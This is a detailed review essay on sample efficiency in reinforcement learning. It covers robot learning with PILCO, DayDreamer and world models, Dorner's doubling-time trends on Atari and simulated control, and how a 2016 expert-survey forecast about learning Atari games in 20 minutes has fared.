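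The model can still be essential to a particular agent. For example, removing EfficientZero's consistency loss cuts its median score by more than two thirds. But most of the reduction in samples needed since DQN does not require a model, so a low sample count on Atari is weak evidence that an agent has learned how its environment works.

The case for models looks stronger on simulated control. On the three tasks Ye and colleagues compared, EfficientZero scored 22% to 77% higher than the model-free agent CURL. However, CURL dates from 2020, and Rainbow's history suggests that a model-free agent retuned for the same amount of data could close some of that gap. Atari 100k may also undervalue models, because agents learn every game from scratch. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a model could carry knowledge from one task to another in ways that a policy or value function can't, and the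 benchmark doesn't measure this.

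## Learning on physical robots: PILCO, DayDreamer and their rivals

Every extra step on a physical robot takes time and money, whereas the step limit on Atari is only a rule of the benchmark. Robots are therefore a better test of whether sample efficiency matters in practice. But results on robots are harder to compare, because projects differ in how much help they get from simulators, recordings and people.

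### Why samples cost more on a robot

A walking robot that acts 20 times a second takes 83 minutes to perform 100,000 actions, while a robot arm that acts once every two seconds takes 56 hours.

Robots also wear out. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick. In early tests, its screws came loose and the plastic gears in its motors wore down. Then the joystick wore out, probably because the robot's movements were too jerky. The builders fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements, and added a reflex that briefly switches off a motor when it draws too much current.

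An emulator restarts a game instantly, but a person often has to pick up a fallen robot or put a dropped object back. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that physical attempts risk unsafe contact and that each shows the result of only one course of action.

### PILCO

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) showed that a robot can learn from very little real experience if its model represents the uncertainty in its predictions. The main test used a cart on a track with a pendulum hanging from it. The controller had to swing the pendulum up and balance it by pushing the cart left or right. The state x consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

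PILCO models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which predicts the change in state as a normal distribution instead of a single value. The distribution is narrow near recorded data and wide elsewhere. With one recorded step, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the variance of a prediction is

1 − k² / 1.01, where k = exp(−d²/2)

and d is the distance from the recorded step, measured in units that the model learns. The variance is 0.01 at the recorded step, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

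To evaluate a policy, PILCO starts with a normal distribution over the initial state. It calculates the distribution of the policy's action and passes both through the model. The exact result is not normal, so PILCO replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and uses that as the input for the next step. Uncertainty therefore carries through the whole predicted trajectory. The quantity to minimise is the total expected cost

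J(θ) = Σ_t E[c(x_t)], with c(x) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x_target‖² / σ_c²)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and σ_c sets how close to the target the state must be for the cost to fall.

This cost encourages useful exploration without a separate bonus. Suppose that σ_c is 1 and the model predicts a mean final state 2 units from the target. If the prediction is certain, the expected cost is 0.98. If it has a standard deviation of 1, the expected cost is 0.85, because the state might end up near the target. PILCO therefore favors the uncertain policy, and trying it yields data where the model is uncertain. When the predicted mean is exactly on target, PILCO favors certainty instead, because the expected cost is 0 with certainty and 0.42 with a standard deviation of 1.

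Every part of this calculation is a smooth formula, so PILCO can compute exactly how J changes with each of the policy's parameters (305 for the cart) and adjust them all together. It improves the policy in the model until J stops falling, runs the policy once on the real cart, adds the new data and refits the model.

PILCO learned the task in a handful of trials, using 17.5 seconds of real experience. Deisenroth and Rasmussen compare this with seven earlier methods that also learned without expert knowledge. All seven needed at least ten times as much experience, although two of them only had to balance the pole without swinging it up. In simulation, PILCO also learned to swing up a double pendulum with 60 to 90 seconds of experience and to balance a unicycle with 20 to 30 seconds.

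PILCO could not do without its model's uncertainty estimates. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept only the mean prediction, it failed even on a simulated cart. The early data contained no states near the target, and the model's predictions there were confident but useless.

PILCO suits problems with a few measurements and a known target state. It is poorly suited to camera images, which contain thousands of numbers. Its Gaussian process also requires inverting a matrix with a row for every recorded step, so the computation grows quickly with experience. Later robot learners mostly use neural networks, which can handle images but need far more data than PILCO's 17.5 seconds.

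### DayDreamer

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) ran the second version of Dreamer on four robots, with the same settings for each and without simulators or demonstrations. The networks trained while the robots moved, so the robots did not have to wait for updates.

The A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour, or 72,000 steps. When the experimenters pushed it with a pole, it learned within 10 minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The reward helped by dividing the task into stages. The robot earned credit for walking only once it was upright and its joints were in roughly the right position. The model-free agent SAC learned only to roll over. These results come from a single training run.

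A UR5 robot arm learned from camera images to move three balls between two bins. It earned +1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it in the same bin, and +10 for dropping it in the other. After 8 hours (about 58,000 steps), Dreamer moved 2.5 balls a minute, which Wu and colleagues describe as close to the rate of people controlling the arm with a joystick. Rainbow and PPO only learned to grasp a ball and drop it again. The XArm, a cheaper and slower arm, reached 3.1 objects a minute within 10 hours, or about 18,000 steps. Its performance collapsed when sunrise changed the lighting, then recovered after about five hours of more training.

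The robot arms give the best evidence that a learned model saves real experience, because rewards were rare and the model-free agents made no meaningful progress. But Rainbow, one of those agents, may have failed partly because of its tuning, since retuning made it at least ten times as efficient on Atari. On the fourth robot, which had to roll to a fixed spot, a model-free agent designed for camera images did as well as Dreamer.

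### A Walk in the Park

Two months later, a model-free method taught the same type of four-legged robot to walk in a third of the time. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, used a version of SAC that updates its value function 20 times after every time step and normalises the numbers inside the network to keep training stable. The robot learned to walk in 20,000 time steps, or 17 minutes of data, and training took 20 minutes in all. It did so in all four runs on flat ground, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

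The task was easier than DayDreamer's. When the robot fell, a policy from an earlier project stood it up again, while DayDreamer's robot had to learn to get up. Smith and colleagues also restricted each joint to a narrow range around a standing pose. In simulation, their agent made no progress without this restriction.

The 20 minutes also exclude preparation. Smith and colleagues tuned the joint controller and compared algorithms in simulation. After early trials on the real robot, they changed the standing pose to reduce failures. They also corrected the reward, because the robot had learned to dive onto its head, which counted as moving forward fast. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can quickly learn to walk without a learned model, but not that model-free learning is three times as efficient as Dreamer.

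A system that needs more steps to learn can still learn in less time. Smith and colleagues compare their own system with a 2019 one by Yang and colleagues, which used a learned model and built-in leg movements to teach a simpler robot to walk. The 2019 system needed 45,000 steps, more than twice as many as theirs, but only ten minutes, because it took far more steps each second.

### Simulation as a substitute

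Many roboticists avoid the problem by training a policy in a simulator and then copying it to the robot. Smith and colleagues cite a controller for the A1 that Kumar and colleagues trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps, 60,000 times as many as Smith's robot needed. Those steps amount to about four and a half months of experience, but a simulator can produce them in a day, and the controller needed no training on the real robot. A robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube was trained on 13,000 years of simulated experience, which took several months to generate.

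Training in simulation shifts the work from collecting data to building the simulator and choosing the training conditions. The policy can fail in situations its designers didn't foresee, and some things, such as soft objects, are hard to simulate accurately.

Javed and colleagues at Keen Technologies measured how much a small mismatch can matter. Their robot watches an Atari game through a camera and plays with an ordinary joystick. The joystick reaches its new position about 165 milliseconds after an image appears on the screen, and the game advances about ten frames in that time. A model-free agent learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pacman, in five and a half hours each, three times the playing time Atari 100k allows. The experiments took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. Javed and colleagues report average reward per step, so these results can't be compared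 with human-normalised scores.

They then moved policies trained for six hours to a second robot and joystick of identical design. Performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The agent improved on the two games where they let it continue learning on the second robot.

Two copies of the same robot usually differ less from each other than a simulator differs from a real robot, so this is evidence for learning on the machine itself. However, these agents had only used one body, whereas simulated training often varies the physics so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. Walking policies trained this way do transfer to real robots, but precise timing is probably harder to transfer.

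### World models trained on recordings

Since 2025, robot world models have relied heavily on recorded data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) starts with a network that learned to predict missing parts of videos in a compressed representation instead of pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), this network trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned how a robot's actions change the representation. It trained on under 62 hours of recordings of a human-controlled Franka robot arm, without rewards or success labels.

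The robot receives a photograph of the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the results of 800 possible actions and keeps the actions whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph. It then draws new candidates near those, and the robot carries out the action that remains after ten rounds. This takes 16 seconds per action. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model, takes four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates.

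The developers tested V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training, in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings. The table compares it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

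Each percentage for a cup or a box comes from 20 attempts, so a success rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 85%. For picking and placing, the robot also received photographs of two intermediate stages, which may be why it did better at this than at grasping alone. Each of these attempts allowed 18 actions, or nearly five minutes of planning. The experimenters tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

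Later work uses more recordings. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same kind of video network but replaces the 62 hours of recordings with a large mix of demonstrations from several types of robot.

Other projects combine recordings with practice. Xue and colleagues taught a robot arm five tasks, starting from 20 human demonstrations and a pretrained video model. Their system, WorldSample, slightly alters action sequences the robot has carried out, predicts a video of each result, and uses a separate model to assign rewards. It trains the policy on both real and predicted attempts, but uses fewer predictions while the policy is still uncertain, because errors would do more damage then. The average success rate was 82%, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, a model-free method with the same demonstrations and rules for human intervention. WorldSample needed 59% fewer training steps, but training time,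 which better reflects the use of the robot, fell only from 83 to 64 minutes.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The best competing policy, π0.5, reached 61.4%. *PlayWorld* (2026) started with a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and fine-tuned it entirely inside a world model, which improved real-world success by up to 65%.

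Training a policy entirely inside a model can still require a lot of work on the robot. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), researchers used a virtual-reality headset to explore their model and find places where its predictions were poor. When policies exploited the model's errors, they also ran those policies on the real robot to collect data that would correct the errors. Training a humanoid robot to grab a box took seven rounds of this process.

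### What the sample counts leave out

| System and task | Real training time | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO, pendulum | 17.5 seconds | A cost function that specifies the target state |
| DayDreamer, walking | 1 hour | A staged reward; people moving the robot back |
| DayDreamer, UR5 arm | 8 hours | Built-in rules for lifting and releasing |
| A Walk in the Park | 17 minutes | Tuning in simulation; a ready-made reset policy; people moving the robot |
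| Kumar and colleagues, walking | None | 1.2 billion simulated steps; work on the simulator |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, pick and place | None | A million hours of video; 62 hours of robot recordings; goal photographs |
| WorldSample, five tasks | 64 minutes per task | 20 demonstrations; a pretrained video model; human interventions |

These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because some of the work they omit is reusable. DayDreamer took 8 hours to teach an arm one task, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses the same 62 hours of robot data for every task it can attempt. If each new task took DayDreamer another 8 hours, it would have used more robot time than V-JEPA 2-AC by the eighth task. But people had to control the robot for those 62 hours, and V-JEPA 2-AC is less reliable than a policy trained for one task.

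### Which tasks still depend on sample efficiency

Learning to walk no longer depends much on sample efficiency, because simulators model walking well enough for policies to transfer to physical robots. For simple picking and placing, which is common in warehouses, robots can increasingly rely on demonstrations and pretrained models, although success rates of 65% to 80% are too low for most commercial use.

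Sample efficiency matters most for tasks that involve precise contact, such as inserting parts and assembling products. Small errors in a simulator or video model can make these tasks fail, and demonstrations don't cover every way an attempt can go wrong. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in 63% of insertions and 10% of assemblies, while WorldSample succeeded in 95% and 42%. Even with demonstrations, a world model and two hours of training, the robot failed at most assemblies. *EXPO-FT* (2026), which fine-tunes a large pretrained robot policy with real practice and human corrections, still describes sample efficiency as a central challenge.

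Sample efficiency also matters after a robot is installed, whatever the task. Parts wear, lighting changes and no two machines are identical. A factory could not easily build a new simulator or record new demonstrations for every change, so a robot that adapts in ten minutes is worth much more than one that needs five hours.

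## Dorner's doubling times for sample efficiency

Dorner measured how fast sample efficiency doubles and knew of no earlier systematic study. If it kept doubling at a steady rate, a robot that needs hours to learn a task today would need only minutes within a few years. He studied 57 Atari games and two sets of simulated control tasks, but had to leave out physical robots because hardly anyone published results on the existing robot benchmarks. On Atari, the number of samples needed for a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months.

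### How Dorner built the trend

Dorner collected papers on popular benchmarks and read off each learning curve how many frames the agent needed to reach a fixed score, such as DQN's median over the 57 games. He dated each result by the first version of its paper. For each date he noted the record, meaning the fewest frames any agent had needed so far, and fitted an exponential curve to the records:

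S(t) = S₀ · 2^(−t/T)

Here S(t) is the number of frames needed at time t, S₀ is the number at the start, and T is the doubling time.

A paper that sets no record still adds a point to the fit, at the level of the old record. This matters a good deal, as four invented papers show:

| Month of publication | Frames this agent needs | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 200 million |
| 12 | 50 million | 50 million |
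| 24 | 60 million | 50 million |
| 36 | 80 million | 50 million |

A fit to all four records gives a doubling time of 20 months. A fit to only the two papers that set records gives six months because it leaves out the two years without progress, so Dorner preferred the first method. He also tried a third method, which fits the record continuously over time, but its result depends on where the data end.

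### Doubling times on Atari and simulated control

The table gives Dorner's doubling times in months for four target scores on Atari, each achieved by a published agent. Double DQN, the dueling network and C51 are later, stronger variants of DQN.

| Target score | All papers | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
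| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling network | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The range of 10 to 18 months comes from the first column. Over five years, a doubling time of 10 months reduces the samples needed by a factor of 64, and one of 18 months by a factor of 10, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of target. The estimate for C51 is very unreliable, ranging from 1.2 to 42.6 months depending on the method. The record for the fewest samples needed to reach its score changed only once in three years.

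Measured progress is faster for the weaker targets, but part of this may be an artefact. Published learning curves rarely reach the score reported by the agent's developers, and DQN's falls short by more than most. Dorner notes that this could make the starting point look worse than it was. He also found no learning curve for the version of MuZero trained on 200 million frames, which probably makes recent progress look slower. But the record when he finished in 2020 dated from 2018.

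Progress also came in bursts. The records barely improved in 2016, then improved quickly after researchers introduced agents that learn the whole distribution of returns. A smooth exponential averages over these changes in pace, so it is a poor guide to progress over the next two years.

For control from simulator states, where the agent receives exact positions and speeds, Dorner used five tasks with two target scores each. The doubling times range from 5 to 24 months and average 11. Both extremes are hard to attribute to the tasks themselves, because the doubling time can change with the target score. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it is 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000.

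Sample efficiency appears to have improved fastest in control from pixels, with doubling times of 4 to 9 months and an average of 5. Ten of the 12 estimates lie between 3.7 and 4.5 months, and the other two are for the higher targets on a single task, Cheetah Run. Despite this agreement, the trend is a poor guide to the next ten years because it reflects early work on a new benchmark with a new goal. The benchmark dates from 2018, so the trend covers less than three years, and it starts from a weak agent. Many of the later papers also focused on using fewer samples, whereas most Atari researchers sought high scores.

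### Growth in the number of samples used

While sample efficiency improved, the largest projects used far more samples. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of frames they used per Atari game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase, or a doubling about every seven months. The equivalent playing time rose from 38.6 days (Dorner writes "hours") to 47.6 years.

Researchers had little reason to limit the number of frames they used, because simulated play became much faster. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, while MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours.

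Without a limit on frames, the best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months, compared with every 23 months for agents restricted to 200 million frames. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress to using more samples and the rest to better algorithms and more computation. This split is rough because each trend is based on only a few record scores. It also depends on counting every doubling of the score as the same amount of progress, which Dorner himself doubts when he argues for measuring samples instead.

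Dorner found that almost all the gains in sample efficiency came from agents that can train on the same experience repeatedly. Model-based agents were important in simulated control, but in 2020 they had not yet used fewer samples than DQN to match its performance on the full set of Atari games.

Tuning also had a large effect. Rainbow became more than ten times as sample-efficient when van Hasselt et al. and Kielak made it update more often. Dorner's Atari trend excludes their results because they used about half of the games. A trend that included them would date the gain to 2019, when somebody first tried the new settings, although Rainbow appeared in 2017.

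### What could bias the trend

That example points to the method's most serious problem. If researchers care more about sample efficiency each year, a trend through their results partly measures their growing interest. Dorner thinks this has probably happened but doubts that the effect is large, because the early agents do not lie far above the fitted line. This is a weak check, because a steady shift in researchers' priorities would also produce a straight line.

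Dorner's choice of tasks probably biases his estimates towards fast progress. He used popular benchmarks because they have enough published results, and benchmarks tend to stay popular while scores on them are still improving. The rates might be different for learning from fixed recordings, transfer from simulators to robots, and games that require long exploration.

The counts also leave out the training runs used for design and tuning. OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2, is an extreme case. Its developers kept changing the network during the first training run, and a rerun with the finished design took less than a third as long. If development always used the same multiple of the final count, including it would not change the doubling time. But if researchers now do more tuning to reach a low final count, the trend overstates the real gain in sample efficiency.

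Noise is a smaller concern for most of the estimates. Dorner recorded the first point at which a curve crossed the target, which may be a lucky fluctuation, and some plots were too coarse to read exactly. If an error makes a sample count too low, that count remains the record until another agent beats it.

However, a trend in the number of samples needed to reach a fixed score may understate progress, because it doesn't count tasks that agents solve for the first time. Solving such a task may represent more progress than solving an old one with half the samples.

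Dorner also shows that his curves can't continue for long. Walker Walk is a control task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk from images. If the trend on this task continued, within six and a half years, or by about 2027, an agent would need only a single sample to reach 400 of 1,000 points. A single sample can't contain enough information to learn to walk, so he expects the exponential trend to break down soon, at least on tasks that agents already learn from relatively few samples.

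### Extending the Atari trend to 2023

EfficientZero provides a simple test of whether the Atari trend continued after Dorner's data end. Ye and colleagues matched DQN's median score with 500 times fewer samples, which is about nine doublings in sample efficiency. Over the 80 months from February 2015 to October 2021, that is one doubling about every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's doubling time of 11 months for the same target. However, EfficientZero played the 26 games of Atari 100k, while Dorner's trend covers 57 games.

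Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues provide a better comparison in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). They tested BBF on 55 games, including 29 outside Atari 100k that turned out to be much harder. They also used "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. After 100,000 steps, BBF roughly matched the interquartile mean that DQN reached after 500 times as much play.

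| Comparison | Games | Period | Fewer samples | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero and DQN | 26 | February 2015 – October 2021 | 500 times | 9 months |
| BBF and DQN | 55 | February 2015 – May 2023 | 500 times | 11 months |
| BBF with fewer updates and DQN | 55 | February 2015 – May 2023 | At least 250 times | At most 12 months |
| BBF with fewer updates and Rainbow after 20 million steps | 55 | October 2017 – May 2023 | 20 times | 16 months |

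On the fuller set of games, the same saving took 19 months longer, which implies the rate Dorner had measured. His trend for DQN's score held up well for more than two years after he published it. Progress is slower when the target is a stronger agent, as it was in his own data.

The agreement is only approximate, because Schwarzer and colleagues use a different average from Dorner. Their text also describes BBF as matching the performance DQN reached after 256 hours of play, rather than after its full 926 hours of training, which would make the saving about 140-fold and the doubling time 14 months. BBF's result also includes gains from frequent updates, which Dorner's trend mostly excludes. If these updates account for a factor of ten, as they did for Rainbow, the 500-fold saving over DQN's full training falls to 50-fold, which implies a doubling time of 17 or 18 months. Such factors may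 not multiply neatly, but the estimate suggests that a large part of the improvement came from updating more often, a change that researchers can make only once.

### From 2021 to 2026

The fastest of Dorner's trends gives a much less plausible result. With a doubling time of five months, sample efficiency would double 14 times in the 70 months from February 2021 to December 2026, cutting the samples needed by a factor of about 16,000. A task that took 100,000 steps at the start would take six at the end. In an Atari game, six steps last 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a point to be scored in Pong.

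Control tasks are the fairer test because the five-month doubling time comes from them. By March 2024, when EfficientZero V2 appeared, the trend implied a saving of about 170-fold, which would reduce 100,000 steps to about 600. An episode on this benchmark lasts 1,000 simulator steps, so an agent would have had to learn the task during its first attempt. Wang and colleagues compared the best agents at budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 steps, where scores were still far enough from perfect for the comparison to be useful. The easiest targets may need fewer steps, but that can't explain a gap of two orders of magnitude.

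The 11-month trend on Atari is less demanding. BBF matched DQN with 100,000 steps in May 2023. To stay on the trend, an agent would have to match DQN with about 6,700 steps, or seven and a half minutes of play, by December 2026.

Published learning curves give some idea of how far away this is. Even with a quarter of its usual updates, BBF needed no more than 50,000 steps to overtake the final scores of several agents from 2022 and early 2023, including DreamerV3, which had used 100,000. So at that time, the number of steps needed could fall by half or more within about a year. More recent gains look smaller. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* combines five copies of BBF into one agent, MeanQ-BBF, which raises the interquartile mean on 26 games from 0.84 to 0.96 after the same 100,000 steps. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes another Q-learning agent, which scores 1,183 on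 Alien after 100,000 steps, compared with 923 for its developers' rerun of the much older SPR and 7,128 for the human reference.

These are scores at a fixed budget, so they don't yield a new doubling time. But if agents could now learn in a few thousand steps what used to take 100,000, researchers would have little use for a 100,000-step benchmark, and Kim still describes it in 2026 as a strictly data-efficient setting. Progress on Atari has probably been slower than the 11-month trend since 2023. This may be partly because researchers have moved on to other problems, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence of what is technically possible.

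### Why a trend in samples is not a trend in compute

Dorner modelled his method on a study of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a network. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, which they describe as efficiency doubling every 16 months.

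Both studies hold performance fixed and measure the resources needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown had the advantage of retraining most of the networks themselves, with nearly the same settings for each. Even so, a smoother schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, often increased the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of two to four. They also found that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, but the doubling time would have changed by less than two months because it depends on the logarithm of the gain.

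Their estimate depended less on the target than Dorner's did. When the target was to match ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, the doubling time was 17 months. But the rate differed a lot between fields. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, so efficiency doubled every six months.

The 16 months for image classification fall within Dorner's range for Atari, but the two figures measure different things. Training compute is roughly

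compute = samples × updates per sample × compute per update

An agent that needs half the samples saves no compute if it makes twice as many updates per sample. Kielak's version of Rainbow made 32 times as many updates per sample and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to reach the same score, so it made about two to three times as many updates in total and used more compute.

DQN made 12.5 million updates in 50 million steps, while BBF made 800,000 in 100,000 steps. BBF therefore reduced the number of steps 500-fold but the number of updates only about 16-fold, and each of its updates takes far more compute because its network is much larger.

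Progress can also consist only of using less compute. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF performs about as well as EfficientZero on Atari 100k with at most a quarter of the GPU time. This advance barely shows on a chart of sample efficiency. By contrast, Lu and colleagues needed over 30 times as long to train DIAMOND as to train DreamerV3 on the same hardware, although both used 100,000 steps per game.

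Further gains in sample efficiency can require much more compute. MeanQ-BBF's five networks evaluate each other's training data, so it needs about eight times as much GPU time as one BBF agent for a 14% higher score. Both agents in that comparison made two updates per step. Raising BBF to its usual eight updates takes about four times the compute and gives a score above 1.0, which looks like a better use of compute, although the scores come from separate experiments. More compute doesn't guarantee a higher score. A single BBF network enlarged to about the same total size as the five took 14 times as much GPU time as the original and scored only 0.72.

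Hernandez and Brown's results show a similar separation in image classification. They split each network's gain into the number of passes through the training images and the compute per pass:

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
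| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much compute. ShuffleNet needed twice as many passes as MobileNet but used about half the total compute. Hernandez and Brown call needing fewer passes data efficiency, but it isn't sample efficiency in Dorner's sense. Every network trained on the same images, and repeating a pass through them requires no new data, just as reusing a replay buffer doesn't.

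The relevant trend depends on what limits the task. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, presents sample efficiency as a separate measure that is key when data is scarce. Using more compute to save samples may gain nothing on a game with a fast emulator but can be well worth it on a robot. A forecast for robots therefore can't substitute a trend in training compute for one in sample efficiency, and it also has to account for the extra compute needed to save each sample.

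## Dated predictions about learning games in limited time

Dorner measured a trend but did not predict when an agent would master any particular game. Other forecasters have predicted dates by which an agent would learn certain games within a fixed amount of play. Hours of play convert directly into steps, but grading these predictions also depends on terms that the forecasters left undefined, and sometimes on experiments that nobody seems to have run.

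### Half of all Atari games after 20 minutes

In May and June 2016, the research group AI Impacts and several academics asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. One task was to beat human novices on half of Atari games, with 20 minutes of practice at each and no game-specific knowledge. Respondents read that DQN already beat professional game testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

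The survey asked the question in two ways, each to a different group of respondents. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

| Question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%? | 2, 5 and 10 years |
| How likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 40%, 75% and 95% |

People asked to name the year by which success would reach a given probability put the chance of success by mid-2026 at 90%, while people asked for the probability of success within a given number of years put it at 40%. The first group's answers imply an even chance in 2021, and the second group's imply one in about 2029 if we draw a straight line between their answers for 10 and 20 years.

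In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues combined the two versions by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance after 6.6 years, or in early 2023. Only 33 people answered this item, so roughly 16 answered each version.

### What agents can do in 18,000 steps

Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the 100,000 steps allowed in the Atari 100k benchmark. Papers rarely report scores that early in training, so we have to reason from scores after longer training.

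BBF, the model-free agent from 2023, roughly matched DQN across 55 games after 100,000 steps. DQN beat professional testers on just under half of its games. This suggests that in 2023 the best agents needed about two hours to reach the survey's 20-minute target, if the human opponent is a tester. With a quarter of its usual updates, BBF needed up to 50,000 steps, almost three times the survey's limit, to overtake the final scores of agents such as DreamerV3, which beats the reference human on only seven of 26 games.

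Going from 100,000 steps to 18,000 requires about two and a half doublings of sample efficiency. At Dorner's rate of one doubling every 11 months, an agent would have matched DQN after 20 minutes of play by about August 2025. Progress on Atari has probably been slower than that since 2023.

The survey also didn't specify which Atari games counted. The 57 games that researchers normally use are a reasonable sample. AI Impacts' *Atari early* explains that 50 of them were drawn at random from 123 games that had a single-player mode and their own Wikipedia page, among other requirements. The 26 games of Atari 100k are easier, so beating novices on 13 of them would not show that an agent can beat them on half of all Atari games.

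### How good is a novice?

The largest uncertainty is the meaning of "novice", which the survey does not define. A novice could be somebody who has never seen the game, or somebody who has played for the same 20 minutes as the agent. The standard human scores fit neither definition, because they usually come from a professional tester with about two hours of practice at each game.

EfficientZero's results give a rough idea of how weak the novice would have to be. If its normalised score on each game rises linearly, it has 18% of its final score after 18,000 steps, or 20 minutes of play. Pong is its 13th-best game out of 26, with a final score of 1.16, which puts it at 0.21 after 20 minutes. EfficientZero would then beat a novice who scores 0.2 throughout on half of the games, but would beat one who scores 0.3 on fewer than half.

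The straight line is only a guess. An agent would have less than 18% of its final score by then if it learns slowly at first, and more if it levels off early. But a first-time player might well score only a fifth as much as a tester with two hours of practice, so EfficientZero may already have met the target on these easier games in 2021.

The definition of a novice also determines which version of the survey question produced the better forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For the forecasts that ran to mid-2026, the scores are:

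| Was the task feasible by mid-2026? | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| No | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The people asked to name a year probably predicted better if the opponent is a complete beginner, but those asked for probabilities probably did if the opponent is a game tester.

The survey counts a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A published success would show that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it isn't, because the labs may not have tried.

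It is also unclear whether the agent may practise on other games first. A similar item in the survey, about playing a random computer game at novice level after ten minutes, explicitly allows training on other games. The 20-minute item rules out only knowledge specific to the game. An agent trained on dozens of other Atari games might be allowed under that wording, although the agents discussed so far start each game from scratch.

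### How later surveys and reviewers treated the item

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey in which researchers asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public" instead of when they would be feasible, so that the forecasts could be checked more objectively. The researchers found that only two of the 2016 milestones had been reached by January 2022, and the 20-minute task was not one of them. They acknowledged that others might already be feasible.

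The two milestones were winning at poker and outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on the amount of play. DeepMind's Agent57 achieved the Atari milestone in March 2020. In 2016, among respondents asked to give a number of years, the median forecast was an even chance of this within ten years, compared with five for the 20-minute task. The experts therefore got the order wrong. They seem to have underestimated how much easier a task becomes when an agent can play without limit. Simulated play is easy to produce, and the largest projects of the time used enormous amounts of it. The mistake is understandable, since beating testers on every game sounds harder than beating novices on half of them.

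Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities graded all 32 forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He judged that ten milestones had been publicly met by February 2023, while the experts had expected about nine. He marked both the 20-minute task and the task of beating testers on all Atari games as not met. His verdict on the Atari task contradicts the one in *Forecasting AI Progress*, even though that milestone had the clearer result.

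Levermore calculated an overall Brier score of 0.21 for the experts, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. His verdict on the 20-minute task doesn't affect this score, because he took the experts' forecast for it as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happened. The overall score is therefore not evidence that the experts understood sample efficiency well. Levermore also found that AI had progressed more slowly than they predicted in game playing and robotics, and faster in text generation and coding.

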